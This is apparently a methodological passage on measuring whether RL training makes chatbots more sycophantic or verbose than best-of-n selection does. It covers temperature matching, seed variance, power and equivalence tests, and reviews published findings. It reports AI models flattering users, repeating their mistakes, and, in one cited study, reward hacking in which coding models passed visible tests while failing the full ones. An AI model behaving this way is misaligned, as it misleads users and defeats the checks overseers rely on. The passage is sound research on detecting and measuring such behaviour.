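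Accuracy also depends on the text around a question, including the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An RL policy trains with its own template, which a reference policy may never have seen. Zhang and colleagues' base model sometimes continued the template instead of answering. Forcing its answers to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to about 35% of the gain from RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies reported in several RL papers with official or standardised figures for the same models. They warn that RL may mainly teach a model to handle the evaluation's format.

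A supervised fine-tuned reference policy has usually been trained on the template already, so this problem is smaller in RLHF, but it returns if developers add a new system prompt for the RL stage. Researchers can test both arms with the supervised model's prompt and again with the RL model's. A gap that appears with only one prompt depends on the format. The length limit should be high enough that almost no answer reaches it, and researchers should report the share of answers cut off in each arm.

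### Sweeping temperature and matching entropy

Each arm should be sampled at several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with nucleus sampling turned off. Best-of-n needs a fresh pool of candidates at each temperature, but neither arm needs more training. All KL divergences should be measured against the same reference policy at temperature 1.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model and comparing the models at their best. That works for finding out which model solves more problems, but it doesn't show what training changed. Sycophancy also has no obvious "best" temperature, and choosing the one with the least flattery might just select the setting that hides the sycophancy.

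Comparing the arms at both equal nominal temperature and equal entropy is more informative. To match entropy, researchers raise the RL policy's temperature until its entropy equals that of the reference policy, which generates the best-of-n candidates. Lowering the reference policy's temperature instead would remove the variety that best-of-n needs. If a gap at equal temperature disappears at equal entropy, sharpening can account for it. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) offers a precedent by recommending an RL training temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3.

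*The Invisible Leash* (2025) measures entropy in two ways. Token entropy is computed from the model's own probabilities and averaged over the positions in each answer. Answer entropy depends on how often each final answer occurs among 32 attempts. Researchers should match token entropy on unrelated prompts, not answer entropy on the sycophancy questions. Those questions have two possible answers, so equal answer entropy would force the agreement rates either to be identical or to add up to 100%, such as 20% and 80%. Researchers should repeat the match for each checkpoint because sharpness changes during training.

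Matching entropy doesn't solve the problem in the opening example. Probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52 have the same entropy, yet greedy decoding still turns the difference into 100 points. For multiple-choice answers, researchers should read the option probabilities directly. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) compares training algorithms by their first-token probabilities for a similar reason, since these depend only on the prompt and not on sampled tokens. For best-of-n, the expected rate can be calculated from the reference policy's probabilities and the reward model's ranking of the options. If a model reasons before choosing, its probabilities depend on the sampled reasoning, so researchers have to average them over many samples.

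These probabilities also allow a stricter test of the temperature explanation. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a baseline that picks the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight. The same baseline would show whether the reference policy could match the RL policy's rate of agreement at any temperature. With two options, no temperature can move a probability of 0.48 above 0.5, so sharpening alone can't explain even a small move to 0.52.

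A paper should report the decoding settings for candidates and final answers separately. AlpacaFarm used different temperatures for best-of-n candidates and PPO's answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) reports sampling its best-of-n candidates at a mixture of temperatures, with a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 160 tokens. For a distilled model, a paper should give the settings for both the answers it was trained on and the answers it generated in the test. It should also give PPO's training temperature because, as Caccia and colleagues argue, a model trained at a high temperature can adapt by sharpening its output distribution, which makes its answers less varied at test time.

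### Should the test use only the deployed setting?

A developer might object that users encounter a chatbot only at its deployed decoding settings, not across a sweep. If it runs at temperature 0.5, its sycophancy at that temperature is what affects them, and a result at matched entropy describes the model at a setting nobody uses.

The objection is right when the question is whether to release the chatbot, so the sweep should include the deployed temperature. But the developers probably chose that temperature to suit the RL model, and it may give best-of-n too little variety among its samples. There is also often more than one deployed setting. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that software typically lets users adjust the temperature. A sweep can also show that the extra flattery disappears at a higher temperature, in which case the developers can raise the temperature and check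 that the answers are still good.

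## Run-to-run variance and statistical power

Two PPO runs with the same reward model, prompts and decoding settings still produce different policies. The random seed determines the order of the training prompts and which responses the policy samples, and small early differences can grow because the policy learns from its own output. If the policy from one PPO run flatters users 4 percentage points more often than best-of-n does, another run might show no gap. Researchers need to know how much runs differ before they can attribute a gap to reinforcement learning.

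### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | Affects PPO | Affects best-of-n | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model seed | Yes | Yes | More reward models |
| Policy-training seed | Yes | No | More PPO runs |
| Choice of test prompts | Yes | Yes | More prompts |
| Sampled responses | Yes | Yes | More responses per prompt |
| Judge's random errors | Yes | Yes | Repeated judgements |

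Best-of-n has no policy-training seed because the policy's weights never change, but its results still depend on the seed used to train the reward model. A new run of best-of-n therefore means training a new reward model and selecting answers with it.

Suppose researchers train $R$ reward models, run PPO $P$ times against each, and test every policy on $m$ prompts. The variance of the average failure rate is roughly

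$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}{RP} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ combines the noise from prompts, sampled responses and the judge. (A judge's consistent bias isn't in the formula, and no amount of repetition removes it.) More test prompts shrink only the last term.

If a policy fails on 35% of prompts, testing it on 10,000 prompts measures its failure rate with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that failure rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run per arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is then 5.7 points, and it would still be 5.7 with a million prompts. Ten runs per arm, each tested on a different 1,000 prompts, would cut the standard error to 1.9 points while still using only 10,000 prompts per arm.

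Retraining a model with a new seed can change its score much more than resampling its outputs does. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and found that retraining moved a standard measure of image quality 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples did. Taking ten times as many samples from one model did not change the spread between models. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three language models trained with different seeds solved 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% of the MATH-500 problems, whereas resampling answers from a single model typically moved its score by about 0.6 points on large test sets.

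An error bar may cover only the noise from resampling a model's answers, which can be smaller than the variation between RL runs. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) gives standard deviations across four rounds of evaluation and states that they don't describe variation between RL runs. Resampling noise can also be large when the test is small, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found for competition mathematics.

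### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of a wrong conclusion. For two arms with the same spread, the usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference researchers want to detect. The value $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\Delta$.

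Take an invented spread of 4 points and an invented true difference of 3. The formula gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80 \times 4}{3}\right)^2 \approx 28 \text{ runs per arm.}$$

Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many.

Pairing the runs, so that both arms of each pair use the same reward model, reduces the number needed. A reward model that happens to score flattery highly raises both arms' rates, and this effect partly cancels out of the difference. If the two rates have a correlation of $\rho$ across reward models, the number of pairs needed is $1-\rho$ times the number of unpaired runs per arm. For example, a hypothetical correlation of 0.6 would cut 28 runs per arm to about 12 pairs. A t-test needs one or two more because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from the same few runs.

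Best-of-n probably varies less than PPO because it has one fewer seed. When the spreads differ, $\sigma_{\text{RL}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{BoN}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{RL}}\,\sigma_{\text{BoN}}$ replaces $2\sigma^2$ in the formula, with $\rho = 0$ for unpaired runs. If PPO has a spread of 4 points and best-of-n has 3, the comparison needs 22 runs per arm, or 10 pairs at the same correlation. The test should also allow for unequal spreads, as Welch's t-test does for unpaired runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares several tests when equal spread and other common assumptions fail.

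The correlation may be much lower than 0.6, because holding one source of randomness fixed doesn't always remove much variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models with different initial weights and data orders. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Sharing a reward model raises the correlation only to the extent that its quirks affect PPO and best-of-n in the same way. At a correlation of 0.2, the example with equal spreads would need 23 pairs.

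### Reward models that differ only in their seed

The best evidence on reward-model seeds comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who used both best-of-n and PPO in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5 language models at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five models at each size that differed only in random seed. They fine-tuned each model into five reward models, again varying the seed, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

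The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than 1 point at every size for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. But they often picked different answers when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-n. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models chose the same summary.

| n | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
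|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The disagreement grows with n, so the spread between runs may grow with the amount of optimisation, although it need not, because different answers can score equally well. With the largest reward models, best-of-64 raised the average score by 2.2 points when measured by the reward model that selected the answers, but by only 1.7 points when measured by reward models with other pretraining seeds.

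PPO produced the same pattern. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries agreed less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. How often the policy wrote lists also depended on the reward model. In the dialogue task, PPO policies trained against three of five reward models formatted roughly half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. A researcher with only one reward model could have had one of those three or one of the other two. Using the same frozen reward model in both arms makes the comparison fair, but the result still comes from only one reward model.

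Eisenstein and colleagues don't report repeated PPO runs with the same reward model and settings, so part of the difference in list-making could come from the policy seed.

### Repeated PPO runs

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also repeated the policy training. They reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they ran supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO with four seeds, and they kept the failed runs in the results.

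Two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs failed severely, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. Both scored higher on the PPO objective, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of their text ran sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Researchers with only one small PPO run could have concluded that PPO ruins summaries or that it works well, depending on the seed.

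In one study, reward models with 2.8 billion parameters varied by only 0.3 points in accuracy between seeds, but by about 15% in the spread of their scores. PPO responds to the size of the scores, so runs with the same penalty coefficient can receive different amounts of optimisation. This makes runs harder to match and adds to the variation between them.

Huang and colleagues had no best-of-n arm, so their runs don't show whether best-of-n with the same reward models would have failed as often.

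Large RL runs can be much more consistent. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics three times using the same recipe. They fitted a curve to each run's share of correct answers to estimate where it would level off. These estimates varied by at most 1.5 percentage points either way, and they adopted 2 points as their margin of error.

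But this recipe, called ScaleRL, combined the design choices that had proved most stable and effective in earlier experiments. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A program also checked the answers, so the runs had no learned reward model whose seed could vary. The 1.5 points may therefore be too low for PPO trained against a reward model.

### Replacing the invented spread

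Measurements from other kinds of training show how much the required number of runs can vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not improve, they blamed their data for weeks and built five more training sets. They then retrained one model with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect they had been trying to explain.

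Two other measurements come from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used RL to train models to write code, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could improve a 4-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the formula's result for each spread, assuming a true difference of 3 points and 80% power.

| Source | What varied | Standard deviation | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
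| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programs that exceeded resource limits, 32B model | 1.3 points | 3 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Most benchmark scores | 1 to 3 points | 2 to 16 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Accuracy on Greek problems | 4.4 points | 34 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Code score, the noisiest result | 6.9 points | 83 |
| *Projected Distillation* | MATH-500 accuracy | 24 points | about 980 |

The smallest entries are too low, because the formula is unreliable for a handful of runs. Each standard deviation also comes from only three seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 28 points. So a pilot with three runs per arm gives a poor estimate of how many runs the full experiment needs.

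None of these spreads is for sycophancy. Researchers have to measure that spread directly, because the spread of one measure is a poor guide to another. All three Greek models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, although their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points. In the code experiment, accuracy varied by no more than about half a point between seeds, while resource-limit failures varied more than twice as much.

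Changing the seed may also miss the largest source of variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used eight seeds with each of three independent draws of training data, in three settings. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and a residual between runs. In RLHF, the annotators and the prompts they saw are a similar draw. Researchers can estimate their effect by training reward models on different subsets of the comparisons. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) calls it risky to compare methods using scores that vary only by seed. It found this or another risky use of seeds in more than half of 85 papers on language processing. Running several seeds is still better than relying on one run, but the resulting interval is probably too narrow.

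### When the average describes no run

The formula works best when runs scatter evenly around an average, and with reward hacking they often don't. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a model to write code with RL and measured the gap between how often it passed the visible tests and how often it passed all the tests. With the coefficient λ set to 0, seven of ten seeds ended in reward hacking, two collapsed and solved nothing, and one did neither. The average gap was 67 points, but the hacking runs had gaps of 88 to 98 points and the other three had gaps of 8 points or less.

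With λ at 10, only two of ten runs hacked. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for seven against two, so ten runs per setting weren't quite enough to confirm even a difference this large at the 5% level.

A small number of runs can also miss an outcome altogether. If one in five PPO runs becomes extremely sycophantic, a set of five runs will include no such run a third of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that risk below 5%. In *Teach it to stop*, a second cluster of results became visible only with the tenth seed. Papers should therefore plot every run and report how many failed, as well as the average.

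### How many seeds the comparisons have used

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the reward model thoroughly but not the PPO run. AlpacaFarm's standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points are what sampling 805 test instructions alone would produce, so they don't appear to include variation between training runs. If each method also had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-n with human feedback would rise from about 2.5 to 3.8 points.

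Studies of RL alone often use three or four seeds, as Huang and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues did. With three runs per arm and a run-to-run spread of 4 points, a comparison has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 12 points. The whole gap between best-of-n and RL was 6 points in the invented example that split sycophancy into steps.

### Reporting the best of several runs

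Researchers sometimes train several RL policies and report only the best. If sycophancy rates are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of five will on average be 4.7 points below the mean. The chosen model's rate may really be that low, but the training method typically produces models with higher rates. Best-of-n has no policy runs to choose from, so this selection favours only the RL arm.

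Choosing the run with the highest reward can bias the result in the other direction. If reward and sycophancy correlate at 0.5 across runs, the highest-scoring of five runs will on average be 2.3 points more sycophantic than a typical run. The problem can be severe, as in the failed runs of Huang and colleagues, where two policies did well on the training objective even though people would find their output nearly unreadable.

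*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), and the paper warned against selecting the top runs. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses RL to improve question answering, avoids this problem by reporting the scores of all three seeds and stating that its main tests use the median one.

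If a developer in practice trains five policies and releases the one with the highest reward, researchers can do the same in the experiment. Training the five policies and choosing one then counts as a single run, and researchers have to repeat the whole procedure for each additional run.

### When 28 runs cost too much

Each of the three ScaleRL runs used about 16,000 GPU-hours. Running 28 of that size would take about 448,000 GPU-hours, roughly as much as the entire study by Khatri and colleagues.

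Smaller models take less compute to train, but their results can be noisier. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, accuracy varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points between seeds at 7 billion parameters, compared with about half a point or less at 32 billion. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of runs needed for the same precision. If compute per run grows in proportion to model size, the smaller model still gives slightly more precision for the same compute. But the result then applies to small models, and the 1-billion-parameter failures suggest that these may overoptimise more easily.

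A fixed number of PPO runs gives a more precise estimate of PPO's average failure rate when the runs are spread over many reward models. Suppose reward-model seeds contribute a standard deviation of 3.1 points and policy seeds 2.5, for a combined standard deviation of 4. Twelve PPO runs then give a standard error of 1.2 points if each uses a different reward model, compared with 1.9 if they share three. A few reward models should still get two PPO runs each, because otherwise researchers can't separate the two sources of variance. Best-of-n adds little compute, since every reward model can score the same pool of answers.

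The analysis should use a hierarchical model with a random effect for each reward model, policy run and prompt, so that 10,000 answers from one policy don't count as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence about PPO. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) splits the variance in this way for models that are trained and then made to forget some of their data, a two-stage process similar to training a reward model and then a policy. If all the policy runs use the same reward model, their spread leaves out the variance from the earlier stage. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation in its own three runs, which shared a starting model and differed by up to 2 points in accuracy.

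*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applied a similar analysis to agents in a grid world, with 30 seeds paired across two model designs. It separated the effects of seeds, maps, their interaction and evaluation noise, and computed intervals by resampling whole seeds. For chatbots, prompts would replace maps, and the interaction term would show whether the prompts that elicit flattery differ from run to run.

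A small experiment should report an interval, because a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" discards most of what it found. Suppose that in four pairs of runs, PPO's sycophancy score minus best-of-n's is +6, +1, +4 and −1 points. The average difference is +2.5, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to +7.4. Researchers can't tell from this whether PPO adds sycophancy, but an increase of 10 points looks unlikely. Other groups can also combine the average and interval with their own results.

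### Testing a claim of no difference

Those four pairs would show "no significant difference", but this would not establish that reinforcement learning is harmless. An experiment with few runs nearly always gives that result, whether or not a real difference exists. To support a claim of no difference, researchers need an equivalence test.

Researchers who want to show that two methods perform equivalently first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant in either direction. They then test whether the true difference is above the lower end of the margin and whether it is below the upper end, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. For the four pairs, that interval runs from −1.2 to +6.2. With a margin of 3 points either way, the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

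Showing that two methods are equivalent takes about as many runs as detecting a difference between them. With the invented spread of 4 points, an equivalence margin of 3 points and a true difference of zero, 80% power requires about 31 runs per arm, or 13 pairs of runs if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.6.

Researchers should base the margin on what matters to users and set it before seeing the results. Khatri and colleagues treat two RL methods as similar if their estimated ceilings are within 2 points, a figure they took from the variation between their three runs. Their experiment couldn't reliably distinguish differences that small from noise, but a developer might still care about a 2-point rise in sycophancy, which would mean 20,000 more flattering answers across a million conversations.

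## Sycophancy and verbosity under best-of-n

Most experiments on sycophancy and verbosity train one policy per setting, so they can't detect small differences between reinforcement learning (RL) and best-of-n. They can still show whether a fault gets worse when a reward model only selects answers. Under this selection, answers usually become longer and more heavily formatted. Sycophancy increases on some questions and decreases on others. With Claude 2's reward model, one form of sycophancy decreased under best-of-n but increased during RL.

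### Claude 2's reward model, used both ways

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran best-of-n with the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They also measured sycophancy at different points during Claude 2's own RL training. The reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

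Three tests measured sycophancy. In the feedback test, a user asks for comments on an argument and mentions liking or disliking it, and the score is how much more positive the comments become when the user likes it. The answer test adds a tentative opinion to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and measures the change in accuracy. In the mimicry test, the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the score is how often the reply repeats the mistake without naming the real poet.

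For best-of-n, Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used the reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew, so of the three types, only feedback sycophancy could have increased under selection. During Claude 2's RL training, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. The team repeated the RL measurements, but not the best-of-n comparison, on an older 52-billion-parameter model trained against a different reward model. In that model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose and mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

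Mimicry sycophancy therefore moved in opposite directions under the two methods, although both used the same scores. We would expect this if RL itself introduced a fault, but the two arms also differed in other ways.

Best-of-n and RL started from different models, since best-of-n selected among Claude 1.3's answers while RL trained the model that became Claude 2. The amount of optimisation didn't match either. By the formula for long answers, best-of-32 has a KL divergence of 2.5 nats, and the paper reports no divergence for the RL run. Best-of-n applied the reward model directly to the poetry questions, whereas RL applied it to Claude 2's training prompts, which may have included no misattributed poems, so the rise in mimicry could come from how the training generalised. The paper also gives no sampling settings for the comparison, and each reward model has only one RL run.

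Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends on the details of the optimisation, and leave the interaction between reward model and algorithm to future work. Their mimicry result is a good reason to run a controlled comparison, but only weak evidence about its outcome.

A second comparison in the same study is much better controlled. The team made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by placing a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for honest answers and the assistant agrees. They then scored the same candidates with and without this exchange. Best-of-n consistently chose more sycophantic answers with the ordinary scores than with the prompted ones. Only the scores differed, so they must have caused the gap. Selecting by Claude 2's reward model could therefore reduce two forms of sycophancy and still leave more of them than a better reward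 model would have.

### When most of the candidates are sycophantic

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could pick out truthful responses from a very bad set of candidates. They collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. They then prompted the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to defend each misconception persuasively, and drew 4,096 responses.

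Best-of-n with Claude 2's reward model made the answers more truthful even here. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the chosen response was sycophantic about 75% of the time with all 4,096 candidates. An ideal selector, which always picks a truthful response if there is one, reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic response above every candidate that refuted the claim, and RL played no part in that selection.

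On these misconceptions, the reward model also scored a sycophantic paragraph above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, but the paragraph was longer and more detailed. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. That figure may be too high for typical answers, because each sycophantic paragraph was the best of 4,096 according to an earlier reward model, and the paper describes no such selection for the corrections.

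### Why sycophancy can rise and fall at once

Experiments by Shapira and colleagues may explain these mixed results. They used prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set released by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user suggests an answer to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses.

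The agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges.

The team next applied best-of-n to a supervised model based on Llama 3. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. They had sorted the prompts using responses from a different model, so the result didn't come merely from measuring the same answers twice. It matches the direction their covariance theorems predict.

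An average sycophancy rate can hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others. Suppose the reward model scores agreement higher on 35% of prompts, and best-of-n raises sycophancy by 20 points on those prompts but lowers it by 15 points on the rest. The overall rate then falls by about 3 points. A test set with enough prompts of the first kind would show a rise, even with the same reward model and the same n. This may explain the falls in answer and mimicry sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues saw.

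The 30–40% figure is uncertain because instructions to agree also change the style of a response. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. Also, about a fifth of the roughly 8,300 prompts listed use a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing isn't a fault.

They also tested a public PPO model trained from the same supervised model and found it more sycophantic than its starting point. The paper doesn't say that this PPO model was trained with any of the three reward models, and it reports no KL divergence for it, so we can't use the result to compare the size of PPO's effect with that of best-of-n.

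Changing the reward scores can also reduce sycophancy without any training. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-n.

### How much of PPO's gain is length

The evidence on verbosity is more detailed. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by Stack Exchange votes) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences). PPO made the answers longer in every case.

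*A Long Way to Go* measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing the scores before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained, and nearly all the rest came from longer answers. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the answers before and after PPO overlapped little in length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which had more overlap, the share was 15%.

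The study had no best-of-n arm that used the learned reward. It did include a baseline that drew eight answers and kept the longest, and it measured how strongly length and reward correlated among eight answers to the same prompt. Together these allow a rough estimate of the missing arm. If length and reward are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{extra length from best-of-8} \approx \rho \times \text{extra length from longest-of-8}$$

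| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, average tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Longest of 8 | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-8 by reward (estimated) | 130 | 228 | 98 |
| PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

On RLCD, best-of-8 would lengthen answers about as much as PPO did. On Stack, it would produce nearly half of PPO's increase, and matching PPO would take about 500 samples. On WebGPT, the same calculation gives billions of samples, far too many for the normal distribution to be a reliable approximation. In practice, best-of-n could not have produced answers as long as PPO's on that dataset.

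PPO may have added length because it optimised the reward harder than best-of-n did. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty coefficient, the average length on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, below the estimate for best-of-8. The same change made almost no difference to length on Stack and RLCD, so we can't assume that a penalty setting has the same effect on every dataset.

### Changing the reward while keeping PPO

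Singhal and colleagues also varied the reward model while keeping the algorithm fixed, which tests more directly where the length comes from. For Stack, they balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between length and reward dropped from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and simulated judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.

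A reward model trained only for harmlessness gave a similar result. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it didn't make answers longer. A refusal is short and usually harmless, so lengthening an answer did little to raise its score.

These runs show that PPO lengthens answers with some rewards but not others. But the correlation doesn't fully predict the change in length. On RLCD, adding mismatched prompts and answers to the training data lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, yet PPO's answers grew from 94 tokens to 112. That could be chance variation between runs, or something else could also have lengthened the answers.

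The preference for long answers is present before any optimisation. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to score 4,000 responses from a supervised model, and longer responses tended to score much higher. Any method that selects high-scoring responses from such a set will usually select longer ones.

### Length and formatting as n grows

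*RRM* (2024) is one of two studies that measured the effect of selection directly. It compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on preferred and rejected answers that were more balanced in length. It used both for best-of-8, best-of-64 and DPO on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, a standard set of instructions. The ordinary reward model led to longer answers in all three cases, so the length bias appeared both with best-of-n selection and with DPO, which trains without reinforcement learning.

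Formatting follows the same pattern. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) applied best-of-n to Llama 3 8B Instruct with four reward models, and the share of answers containing bold text or lists rose with n for all four. Three of the reward models were trained on extra data that favoured particular formats, which typically made the effect stronger. Eisenstein and colleagues found that PPO produced many more lists under some reward models than under others, so excessive formatting appears with both methods, though no study compared them at equal optimization pressure.

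In AlpacaFarm, best-of-16 produced about four-fifths of PPO's increase in length. But Gui and colleagues found that best-of-8 hardly changed the average length on Anthropic's dialogue data, even though it won most comparisons with the starting model. The increase under best-of-n depends on the correlation between length and reward, which may have been weaker for their reward model. In the same study, DPO and IPO made responses longer than best-of-8 did, which shows that training on preferences can add length that selection doesn't, even without RL.

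Singhal and colleagues also found that DPO lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack (close to PPO's 257) and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and related methods to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They measured how well an answer's length predicted how much training had raised its probability. Length predicted the change best in the smallest model and in models with small KL budgets. If PPO behaves the same way, length should account for more of the change early in a run than later. Best-of-n can match only that early part, and a comparison limited to it might make both methods look like little more than ways of choosing longer answers.

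### Length that doesn't come from the reward

RL can also lengthen answers because of how the algorithm spreads reward over tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes how this happens in GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage (its score relative to the rest of its group) by the number of tokens in the answer. An incorrect answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.0025 if it has 400. GRPO therefore penalizes long incorrect answers less per token. Among correct answers, it favors short ones, because they get more credit per token.

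The same paper found this bias in a form of supervised fine-tuning that learns from both correct and incorrect answers, which produced longer outputs than a version trained only on correct ones. So this kind of length growth depends on how a method weights incorrect answers and isn't unique to reinforcement learning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards incorrect answers, so it would avoid the incentive to make them long.

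*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems it could never solve, so every answer earned the same reward of −0.5. PPO averages its loss over the tokens in an answer, and the loss fell as answers became longer. The paper concludes that minimising the loss drove the growth in length. It also shows that changing how PPO assigns credit to earlier tokens can push towards shorter answers, again regardless of correctness.

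Best-of-n could not have lengthened those answers, because it picks at random when every candidate has the same score. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective would also stay at the reference policy, since adding a constant to every reward does not change that solution. The extra length must therefore come from the training procedure. But both experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and neither measured how much length the same effect adds when a learned reward model scores ordinary conversation.

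Researchers could measure how much the algorithm itself lengthens answers by running PPO with a constant reward on the same prompts. They could also apply the equal-score test to length. If PPO's answers to a prompt are longer on average than reference answers with the same score, training has added length by some means other than raising the score. This test needs no human ratings, only the lengths and scores that an experiment already records.

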